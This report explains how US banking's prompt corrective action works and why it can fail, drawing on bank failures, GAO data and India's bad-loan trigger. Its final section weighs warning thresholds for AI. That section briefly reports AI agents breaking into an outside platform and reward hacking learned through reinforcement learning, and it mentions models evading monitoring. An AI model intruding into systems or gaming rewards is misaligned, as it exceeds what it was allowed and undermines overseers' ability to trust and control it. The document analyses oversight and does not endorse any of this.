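Earlier restrictions might have reduced the loss. First Republic's assets grew by almost $32 billion in 2022, even as interest rates rose. But it had already added $82 billion from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, when rates were low. To prevent much of the damage, the FDIC would have had to restrain a well capitalized bank before rates rose, because of the risk that they would rise. The case for earlier action is stronger for SVB, which repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022.

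### Republic First's slower failure

Republic First Bank, an unrelated bank in Philadelphia with assets of $5.9 billion, did reach the lowest tier before it closed on April 26, 2024. Its failure cost the fund an estimated $667.1 million, about 11% of its assets.

Rising interest rates had reduced the value of Republic First's bonds too, but the losses affected its capital only when it changed its accounting. According to the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024), the bank first decided it could no longer hold its held-to-maturity bonds to maturity, so it reclassified them as available for sale. It then decided it would probably have to sell them before their value recovered, because it was short of cash. Because of this second decision, it had to deduct the losses from its income, which made it critically undercapitalized.

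The bank had been in trouble for much longer. Its directors and managers were in conflict, it had no adequate strategic or capital plan from October 2022, and several attempts to raise capital failed. If the capital rules had counted the fall in the bonds' value as it happened, the mandatory steps could have started while there was more time to find investors or a buyer.

The accounting firm Sikich, which conducted the review, judged most of the FDIC's supervision timely and adequate. The exception was that, after a visit in November 2023, the FDIC replaced a recommended formal order without documenting adequate reasons. The FDIC also granted waivers that let the bank use brokered deposits, which added about $300 million to the bank's insured deposits. The waivers gave the bank more time but increased what the deposit insurance fund might have to pay.

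### Failures in 2026

Seven American banks had failed in 2026 by the end of November, according to *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024* (Duster, 2026). The table shows six of them. The figures for the smaller banks come from *$261 million Chicago bank becomes first to fail in 2026* (RegReport, 2026), Orrick (2026) and Dodd Frank Update.

| Bank | Closed in 2026 | Last reported assets | Estimated loss | Loss as a share of assets |
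| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan Capital, Chicago | January 30 | $261 million | $19.7 million | 8% |
| A state-chartered bank in LaGrange, Georgia | May 1 | $288 million | $97 million | 34% |
| Kentland Federal, Indiana | July 10 | $3.7 million | $1.2 million | 32% |
| Small Business Bank, Kansas | July 17 | $73 million | $5.7 million | 8% |
| Tioga-Franklin, Philadelphia | August 21 | $68 million | $5.5 million | 8% |
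| United Fidelity, Indiana | November 27 | $5.9 billion | $1.83 billion | 31% |

Small Business Bank is the kind of case Congress had in mind in 1991. It lost money for years under close supervision, and the Federal Reserve took PCA enforcement action against it. Orrick reports that Kansas's regulator closed the bank once losses had left it critically undercapitalized. It did not take a run by customers to close it, and the deposit insurance fund's loss was modest.

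United Fidelity's failure was the most expensive since First Republic's, according to *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years* (McGreevy, 2026). If the bank still had positive capital in its last accounts, a loss of 31% implies that its assets were worth at most about 69 cents for each dollar on its books. The same reasoning gives about 66 cents at the Georgia bank. These gaps between book value and actual value are as wide as those at many banks that failed after 2007, and much wider than at SVB. Both losses exceed the $50 million threshold at which the law requires a material loss review, so inspectors general will have to establish when each bank's reported capital fell and what its regulator did before then.

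## Would triggers other than capital work better?

The large banks that failed in 2023 met every capital requirement, and many of the banks that failed after 2007 had done so until a few months before they closed. Critics of PCA have therefore proposed noncapital triggers, which would require regulators to act when, for example, a bank has too many bad loans or depends too heavily on deposits that customers could withdraw at once. Such a trigger has to give earlier warning than capital without catching too many sound banks. It should also be hard for a bank to avoid by changing how it reports.

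### GAO's model of bank failure

In 2011 GAO built a statistical model to see whether other figures in banks' accounts would have predicted the failures of the crisis. GAO took five measures that economists had used to predict earlier waves of failures and added a sixth for how concentrated a bank's lending was. The last column of the table shows how a bank's chance of failing within a year changes when one measure rises by a standard deviation, a typical difference between banks. For a bank with average figures, that chance starts at 2.8%.

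| Measure | How GAO calculated it | Change in the chance of failure (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | Equity ÷ assets | −2.7 |
| Earnings | Net income ÷ assets | −0.7 |
| Bad loans | Overdue loans, loans no longer earning interest and repossessed property ÷ assets | +5.0 |
| Securities | Securities ÷ liabilities | −0.5 |
| Unstable funding | Certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more ÷ liabilities | +0.3 |
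| Loan concentration | Index of how unevenly loans are spread across sectors | +0.9 |

Capital was one of the two strongest predictors of failure within one year, so the results do not support dropping it. But it was much less useful for predicting failure within two years. Its weight in GAO's model fell by more than three-quarters, while the weights on earnings and bad loans rose by about half. The forecasts also became less accurate. On a scale from 0 (the model explains nothing) to 1 (it explains everything), the five original measures scored 0.47 at one year and 0.22 at two.

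The averages for banks that later failed show why bad loans give more warning.

| Date | Leverage ratio, failing banks | Bad loans, failing banks | Bad loans, healthy banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2006 | 11.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| End of 2007 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| End of 2008 | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| Mid-2009 | 4.3% | 11.3% | 3.0% |

By the end of 2007, the failing banks had three times as many bad loans as healthy ones, but their average leverage ratio was still almost twice the 5% needed for the top tier. Their average ratio was above 5% even a year later.

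GAO's model could pick out banks that the capital tiers had missed. Twenty-five banks failed without first entering the lower tiers. Using accounts from early 2008, the model put their average chance of failure over the next year at about 20%, much the same as for other banks that failed, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

The test was fairer than many retrospective tests, because economists had chosen the five main measures in the 1990s. But GAO set the weights using the same failures it was trying to predict, and it did not check the model against later ones. It also compared each failed bank with only two healthy banks from the same state. Across the industry, healthy banks outnumber failing ones by far more than two to one, so the model overstates a bank's chance of failing. Even if its estimates were accurate, a bank with a 20% chance of failing would probably survive.

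### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 300 of 8,000 banks are going to fail, and a trigger flags 80% of them but also 5% of the sound banks. It would flag 240 failing banks and miss 60. It would also flag 385 sound banks, so more than 60% of the banks it flagged would be sound.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose early action saves the insurance fund $20 million for each failing bank and costs $5 million in lost lending, extra work and unnecessary capital for each sound one. The table compares this trigger with a stricter one that catches only 50% of failing banks but flags just 1% of sound ones. All the figures are invented.

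| | Failing banks caught | Sound banks flagged | Savings ($m) | Cost ($m) | Net benefit ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad trigger, 300 failures | 240 | 385 | 4,800 | 1,925 | 2,875 |
| Strict trigger, 300 failures | 150 | 77 | 3,000 | 385 | 2,615 |
| Broad trigger, 10 failures | 8 | 400 | 160 | 2,000 | −1,840 |
| Strict trigger, 10 failures | 5 | 80 | 100 | 400 | −300 |

In the crisis, the broad trigger is slightly better than the strict one, but the strict one would be better if a false alarm cost $6 million instead of $5 million. In quiet years both do more harm than good, which helps explain why a trigger that looks obvious after a crisis loses support a few years later.

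A trigger that responds to changing conditions could flag fewer sound banks in quiet years. Few banks have many bad loans in a boom, so a bad-loan trigger would flag far fewer than 5% of sound banks then. A trigger based on permanent features of a bank's business, such as lending mainly to property developers, would keep flagging roughly the same banks every year.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the trigger requires. If regulators only had to examine the bank within 90 days, at perhaps $100,000 per examination, the 385 false alarms would cost $38.5 million. The examinations could still be valuable, since out-of-date examinations were the main reason for late action in New England around 1990. Stopping dividends or dismissing managers on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

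### Bad loans

Bad loans have the best record of the possible triggers. In GAO's survey of regulators, researchers and bankers, 26 of the 28 who answered said that a trigger based on asset quality would make PCA more effective. It would take effect earlier than a capital trigger in a property slump, and outsiders could check it against a bank's public Call Report.

A bank can put off classifying a loan as bad by extending it before the borrower misses a payment, or by lending the borrower more money to pay the interest. Banks already have some reason to do this, and a trigger based on bad loans would give them another.

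A coverage ratio divides the resources a bank has to absorb bad loans, its capital plus its allowance for loan losses, by the amount of those loans. Suppose two banks each have assets of $1,000 million, capital of $60 million and an allowance of $10 million. The first has bad loans of $20 million and the second has $70 million. Both have a leverage ratio of 6%, but the first bank's coverage ratio is 3.5 and the second's is 1.

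Managers also cannot improve the coverage ratio by keeping the allowance too small. If the second bank adds $12 million to its allowance, its capital falls by the same amount before tax, which cuts its leverage ratio to about 4.9%. Its coverage ratio is still 1, because the numerator includes both capital and the allowance. Managers can still improve the coverage ratio by hiding bad loans.

No measure of bad loans would have caught the large failures of 2023, because those banks' borrowers were mostly paying on time. At the end of 2022, First Republic had a leverage ratio of 8.5%. According to the FDIC OIG, the market value of its loans was $22.2 billion below book value, and its securities had another $5.3 billion in unrealized losses. Together, these losses exceeded the bank's equity.

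A trigger based on unrealized losses would have worked at First Republic only if it had included losses on loans. Call Reports give the market value of a bank's securities but not of the loans it means to keep. Banks with traded shares do disclose the market value of those loans in the notes to their accounts. In July 2023 regulators proposed to make large banks deduct unrealized losses on available-for-sale securities from their regulatory capital, but First Republic had only $471 million of such losses.

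### Loan concentration

GAO's concentration index adds up the squares of the percentages of a bank's loans that go to each sector, so a bank that lends everything to one sector scores 10,000. In early 2008, commercial property made up 59% of loans at banks that later failed and 39% at healthy ones. Calculated from each group's average loan portfolio, the index is about 4,090 for the failing banks and 2,820 for the healthy ones. Among banks with the same share of commercial property loans, those with more concentrated lending were still more likely to fail, which suggests that the index could also be useful in a slump that starts in another sector.

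A concentration trigger would give early warning, since a bank takes years to build up a concentrated portfolio. But many specialized banks are sound, and a bank in a farming town may have few borrowers other than farmers. The concentration index is also sensitive to definitions, and was a weaker predictor when GAO counted apartment buildings as residential property rather than commercial. Regulators tried in the 1990s to build concentration into the risk-based capital ratios, but could not find a reliable enough measure and left the matter to examiners. Of the 29 people in GAO's survey, 20 thought a concentration trigger would help, a smaller majority than for a trigger based on bad loans.

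### Liquidity and uninsured deposits

In early 2006, the banks that later failed held securities equal to 15% of their liabilities, compared with 23% at healthy banks. This gap appeared before the gap in bad loans, but it changed little as the crisis approached, so regulators could have used it to tell which banks were more fragile but not when they would fail.

Heavy dependence on uninsured deposits is a similar sign. It would have flagged all three large banks that failed in 2023, along with others that never suffered a run. Stress tests try to be more precise by estimating how much money depositors might withdraw in a crisis. But in October 2022 FDIC examiners judged First Republic's stress test severe enough. The following spring, the bank withstood withdrawals of more than $100 billion but then failed.

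Liquidity triggers can also defeat their own purpose. If a bank faces penalties whenever its cash and easily sold bonds fall below $10 billion, it cannot freely use that $10 billion to pay depositors in a run. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that such penalties could make banks hoard the assets they hold for emergencies. A public penalty could also alarm the depositors it is supposed to protect. Both problems are smaller if the trigger applies well before a run and requires a bank to change its funding over several quarters.

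### Market prices

Share and bond prices change daily and reflect the opinions of people with money at stake, so in principle they could give faster warnings than quarterly accounts. A bank also has more trouble manipulating its share price than its loan allowance, though other people may be able to manipulate the price. The Federal Reserve officials objected that if traders knew a certain price would force regulators to act, they would have a reason to push the price to that level. For example, an investor who had bet against a bank's shares would profit if selling more of them triggered a ban on dividends that lowered the price further.

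Triggers based on share prices can also be circular. If investors expect regulators to rescue or repair any bank whose shares fall to $10, they may keep buying at $12, so the price never reaches the trigger. Most small banks have no actively traded shares. Stock analysts were also optimistic about SVB shortly before its run, which suggests that investors can overlook losses that a bank has published.

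### Examination ratings

CAMELS ratings cover things that no accounting ratio measures, such as whether the directors understand the bank's risks, and every insured bank already has one. Banks that failed without entering the lower tiers had an average composite rating of 2.13 in early 2008, compared with about 1.75 for healthy banks. The difference is real, but both averages are close to 2, which counts as satisfactory.

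On their own, the ratings predicted failure less well than GAO's six financial measures, scoring 0.26 at one year against 0.47. Adding the ratings to those measures raised the score to 0.48. The increase was statistically significant, so examiners knew something that the accounts left out, but it barely improved the forecasts.

Regulators assign these ratings themselves, so a mandatory ratings trigger would also give them a reason to delay downgrades, just as an accounting trigger gives banks a reason to adjust their figures. Federal Reserve officials put off downgrading SVB even though a lower rating only made enforcement more likely. They might have waited longer if a rating of 3 had required them to restrict the bank's growth.

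### India's bad-loan trigger

India has used a trigger of this kind since December 2002, when its bank supervisor, the Reserve Bank of India, introduced a PCA scheme based on capital, bad loans and return on assets. The scheme measures net bad loans, which are bad loans minus the money already set aside for them, as a share of net loans. Banks originally faced action when this share passed 10%.

The Reserve Bank tightened the scheme in 2017, after a review forced banks to admit to far more bad loans than they had reported. Since then a bank has entered the first of three stages when its net bad loans reach 6%, the second at 9% and the third at 12%. A shortage of capital can also put a bank in any of these stages. Early steps include limits on dividends, and later ones include limits on new branches. A revision that took effect in January 2022 dropped return on assets as a trigger but kept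 bad loans.

The 2017 rules reached many more banks than American PCA usually does. By early 2018, 11 of India's 21 state-owned banks were under restrictions, and that May the Reserve Bank stopped one of them, Dena Bank, from making new loans. Lending by the restricted banks shrank while private banks expanded. The government complained that the scheme was depriving small businesses of credit, and the disagreement became part of a public quarrel with the Reserve Bank in late 2018. The Reserve Bank argued that weak banks should not be growing and that healthier ones could take over their customers.

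Several of the banks recovered, and the last of the 11 left the scheme in September 2022. It is hard to tell how much the restrictions helped, because the government also put large amounts of capital into the same banks. New capital also affects the trigger directly. Suppose a bank has loans of 100, of which 12 are bad, and has set aside 5. Its net bad loans are 7 out of 95, or 7.4%. If the government provides 3 in new capital and the bank sets aside another 3, the figure falls to 4 out of 92, or 4.3%. The bank can then leave the scheme although no borrower has repaid anything. The bank really can absorb more losses, but India's trigger is therefore partly a capital measure too.

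The trigger also depends on honest reporting. Yes Bank, a large private lender, reported bad loans of 7.5 billion rupees for March 2016, but inspectors found about 49 billion. The Reserve Bank never placed Yes Bank under PCA, and had to freeze withdrawals and organize a rescue in March 2020. India's experience suggests that a bad-loan trigger is practical and can restrict banks before their capital runs out, but that it can also restrict half the banks in an important part of the system at once, which tests a regulator's willingness to keep it in force.

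### Why the United States has kept to capital

In GAO's 2011 survey, 23 of the 29 respondents wanted to modify PCA, and none ranked leaving it unchanged among their top three options. They disagreed on what to change. Twelve put adding a trigger in their top three, 12 put adjusting the capital thresholds to each bank's risks, and 10 put raising all the thresholds.

GAO recommended that regulators consider all three changes and propose legislation through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main financial regulators. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC agreed to consider them but stressed the higher capital requirements they were already preparing. The FDIC also warned that noncapital triggers seemed to carry a "greater risk of unintended consequences". GAO answered that the basis for this concern was unclear. In 2013 regulators raised several of the capital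 thresholds, the option that fitted work already under way, but added no other trigger.

By then Congress had ordered something similar for the largest financial groups. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to write, by January 2012, early remediation rules for large bank holding companies and certain other financial firms. The rules had to use forward-looking measures as well as capital, and to require stronger action as a firm's condition worsened.

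The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 with triggers that included market prices, but never finalized it. Its officials told GAO that commenters had raised substantial questions and that other rules now served much of the same purpose. For example, large groups must limit payouts when their capital falls, and must report a shortage of liquid assets and plan how to correct it. The officials also raised the objections to market and liquidity triggers described above. These are good reasons to design the triggers carefully but weaker reasons to have none, since the law did not require those particular triggers. The officials acknowledged that parts of section 166 remained unimplemented.

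Later failures led to more recommendations, but little has come of them.

| Recommendation | Made by | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work with other regulators to evaluate noncapital triggers under section 39 | FDIC OIG, November 2023 | The FDIC agreed and promised to finish by July 2024 |
| Require noncapital triggers by law | GAO, March 2024 | Congress had not acted by February 2026 |
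| Give examiners measurable criteria for escalating concerns | GAO, March 2024 | The Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures in August 2026 |
| Finish the section 166 rule | GAO, November 2024 | In May 2025 the Federal Reserve said it would continue to assess its options |

The FDIC introduced one partial substitute. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider escalating any serious concern that a bank has not corrected by the next examination cycle, and to explain in writing if they decide not to. This is in effect a trigger based on time, so nobody has to measure how bad the problem is. GAO noted that this requirement would have made examiners consider stronger action against Signature as early as 2019, though it would not have required them to take any.

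Another attempt came in October 2023, when the FDIC proposed enforceable standards for governance and risk management at larger banks, but it had withdrawn the proposal by May 2025, according to GAO.

Regulators have their own reasons to prefer discretion, but Congress and the banks are obstacles too. Some officials said in 2011 that an early trigger would be effective only if Congress extended the powers in section 38, such as dismissing managers, to banks that still had enough capital. Congress had already given up the numerical standards in section 39 after banks complained. A noncapital trigger would restrict banks that are still profitable and can cite healthy capital ratios, so they would be well placed to object.

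### A narrower view of early action

Since 2025 American regulators have moved to limit when they can act against a bank whose finances still look sound. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual legal ground for a cease-and-desist order. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

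Some courts had relied on a 1966 description, which covered imprudent conduct whose possible consequences included "abnormal risk or loss or damage". Under the new definition, the conduct must have materially harmed the bank's finances already, or be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. If a practice has a one-in-five chance of ruining a bank, the risk is abnormal, but it is harder to say that harm is likely. An examiner might still argue that the practice presents a material risk to the fund.

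The rule sets a somewhat lower standard for a matter requiring attention, which is an examiner's written demand that a bank correct a problem. To issue one, examiners must reasonably expect material harm or have found a violation of banking law. They can still mention weaknesses in policies and procedures, but only as observations the bank may ignore.

The OCC and FDIC's rule *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) cites SVB in its preamble as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. The argument has some merit, because SVB had far more open findings about its technology than about interest rate risk. An examiner following the new rule might have spent more time on SVB's bonds.

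The higher standard of proof could have had the opposite effect. In 2021 SVB was profitable and growing, and interest rates were low. Before rates rose, its examiners would have had to show that material harm was reasonably foreseeable. Federal Reserve staff already felt pressure to collect more evidence before they criticized a bank.

Some commenters on the rule argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this and that it did not match their own experience. GAO's results give each side some support. Examination ratings, which include judgments about management, contained information missing from the accounts but improved the predictions very little. This is weak evidence about management itself, because the composite rating combines management with five other components.

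The OCC's new enforcement policy, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), similarly tells staff to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and usually to give a bank time to correct a problem before they escalate. It also lists conditions under which the OCC may set a higher capital minimum for an individual bank. These include a leverage ratio below 8%, a composite rating of 4 or worse, and ratings of 4 or worse for at least two of asset quality, liquidity, earnings and sensitivity to market risk. Several of these conditions resemble the noncapital triggers that GAO wanted, but they allow the OCC to act without requiring it to.

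### The case for acting on weak management

*Act early or pay later* (Balan, Restoy and Zamil, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same failures. The paper reviewed supervision in eight jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. It argued that nearly all bank problems begin as weak governance, poor risk management or an unsustainable business model. Good market conditions can hide these faults for years, and a bank can meet every numerical requirement until depositors lose confidence.

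One of their suggestions is a "weakest link" rating, in which a poor score in any area worsens the overall rating. Signature's liquidity rating was 3 from the 2019 examination cycle, so its composite would have been at least 3, the level at which the FDIC typically takes enforcement action. SVB's composite would probably have changed little before August 2022, because examiners were still generously giving the bank good scores for management, liquidity and market risk.

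Balan and colleagues also recommend structured procedures for escalating action when a bank does not fix its faults, but they regard supervisors' judgment as essential to the whole process. Their evidence comes largely from interviews, official documents and inquiries into banks that failed. Such inquiries almost always find bad management, but they don't show how many badly managed banks survived, so they can't be used to estimate the number of false alarms.

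The Federal Reserve moved in the other direction in November 2025, when it changed its ratings for large banking groups. A group with deficient governance and controls can now count as well managed if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Tarullo calls this paradoxical in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), because a bank can appear to comply with the capital rules while its activities undermine the safety those rules are meant to provide.

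Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, also doubts that supervisors would do much better under leaders who wanted them to be tough. Supervision at SVB, Signature and First Republic fell short for several years, under officials appointed by presidents of both parties. Banks complain to a supervisor's superiors or to Congress when the supervisor is too strict, but hardly anyone notices when a supervisor is too lenient, and the damage may not appear until a shock years later. When senior officials respond by giving examiners detailed procedures, they discourage the independent judgment that makes supervision useful. Tarullo thinks modest reforms would help only a little, and that artificial intelligence may eventually be the best way to reduce these problems.

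This analysis gives some support to mandatory triggers, although Tarullo's own subject is supervisors' judgment. If the law required action when bad loans passed a published level, outsiders could see that a bank had reached it and ask what its regulator had done. They could not do this if the trigger were a confidential examination rating. But a published trigger would share the weakness Tarullo sees in existing rules. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so rules rely on substitutes such as capital, and a fast-growing bank can take risks that the substitute leaves out. Bad loans, for example, would have been a good substitute in 2007 but a poor one in 2022.

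## What could take the place of the capital ratio for AI systems?

A scheme like PCA for artificial intelligence would attach duties to warning thresholds, which are levels of capability, behavior or risk set below a prohibited level. The banking record suggests that regulators must be able to measure whatever replaces capital, and must get new figures often and before harm occurs. The measure should also be hard for the regulated companies to distort. Book capital meets the first two requirements fairly well, since anyone can work out a leverage ratio from a quarterly Call Report. It does badly on the other two because it tends to fall late and managers can overstate it.

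Capital also absorbs losses, so holding more of it makes a bank safer. The candidates for AI measure how much a model can do, how it behaves or what has already gone wrong, and none would cover the cost of an accident.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it from the chips and hours used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. Laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

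Compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, co-founders of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years by one that takes 2 × 10^25, which would fall below the American threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

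Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold would still go out of date. Compute seems best used the way asset size is used in banking, to decide who gets closer supervision, and it's a poor way to tell when a model has become dangerous.

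### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Regulators could instead look for the capabilities they fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological weapons attack, with and without a model's help. Some developers decide in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

Such tests measure something close to the harm in question, but their results can be imprecise. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so a regulator could not rule out that the model made no difference.

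Automated tests are cheaper to repeat, but they become too easy as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key cannot score much above 93%. A 90% threshold would have seemed demanding in 2020 but would barely distinguish between recent models.

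METR, which evaluates AI models, tries to avoid this ceiling by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. But it is hard to find enough long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If duties began at 24 hours, that interval would include values well below and far above the threshold.

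How well these tasks represent real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A threshold based on benchmark tasks might therefore take effect well before models can do comparable work in practice. An early trigger is safer than a late one, but it adds to the false alarms.

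Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". But they are still the only possible replacement for the capital ratio that tests directly for a dangerous ability before somebody uses it.

### Incident counts

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incidents are evidence of what models do outside tests, which may have little to do with their size. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 training-compute threshold had left that case outside regulation, IT之家 reported.

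Incidents would trigger duties late, as capital does, because something has to go wrong first. Serious incidents are also too rare for a yearly count to be reliable. If a developer averages two a year, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven. A developer that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than a careless one. If duties depended on the total, the careful developer would face them sooner and have a reason to monitor its models less closely.

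Some of these problems disappear if a single incident of a defined kind, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, is enough to trigger action. Regulators would then need proof that the incident happened rather than a reliable rate of such incidents, but they would still be acting after the first one.

### Perplexity

Large language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The score is 0.69 if *p* is always one half and 0.29 if it is always three quarters.

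On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this score to set "common limits" for the industry. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet an agreed milestone. OpenAI's published scores for its own models are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, but he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

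Perplexity summarizes broad ability in one number and, unlike a benchmark score, does not soon reach a ceiling. It also reflects better training methods, which a measure of compute does not. A METR employee made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures alongside Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reported them.

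| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Capability also rose with almost no change in loss across three successive Claude Sonnet models, whose capability scores went from 130 to 140.5.

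Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the score misleadingly poor, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining or using test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so this would barely affect sales. To lower a capability score, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

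Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and their values of −ln *p* add up to 96. If one model's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's splits it into 160, their scores are 0.80 and 0.60. Developers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard. Developers would still need to agree on the test text, since OpenAI used a small sample of its own code.

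Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers under a limit might build smaller pretrained models and apply more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models found less misbehavior in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, though Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary. However, models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

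Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and both have an interest in which measure becomes the limit. Still, the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, though Pachocki did not propose that. Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. PCA similarly uses several imperfect ratios, and a bank's worst one determines its tier. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that distorted one measure would gain little unless it distorted the others too.

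### Mehta's three metrics

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply bank regulation to AI measurement. It draws on Basel III, the international capital rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, rather than PCA. Basel III mainly determines how large a safety margin a bank needs, while PCA determines what happens when that margin shrinks. Mehta applies Basel III's approach to models that developers use internally, often before the public can use them.

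Mehta's first metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* rates its autonomy and *R* its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where the most autonomous system in the industry scores 1 on *A* and the most widely deployed scores 1 on *R*.

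Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = the sum of *h* × *ι* × *α* over all groups of testers

Here *h* is a group's hours, *ι* its independence from the developer and *α* its access to the model. *α* is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the public interface. The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

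Mehta works through an invented example, Model X, a research agent used by about 400 people at its developer. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, and evaluators rate the model's autonomy at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15. Multiplying these three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which raise the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10^25. The top tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so the incomplete disclosure subjects the model to stricter requirements.

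| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | – | – | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Its ARS of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. It would face tighter restrictions until it had an independent evaluation. The weights give the developer a sensible incentive to grant the institute full access, because the institute could then close the gap in 412 hours, while the developer's own team would need another 1,373.

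Trailing averages over weeks to a few quarters would set the basic requirements, because developers would find it harder to time a release around a moving average than around a fixed line. Hard triggers would also let controls tighten at once if a model crossed a preset line on a dangerous-capability test. Regulators would watch for patterns across companies too, such as the same method of bypassing safeguards working at two of them.

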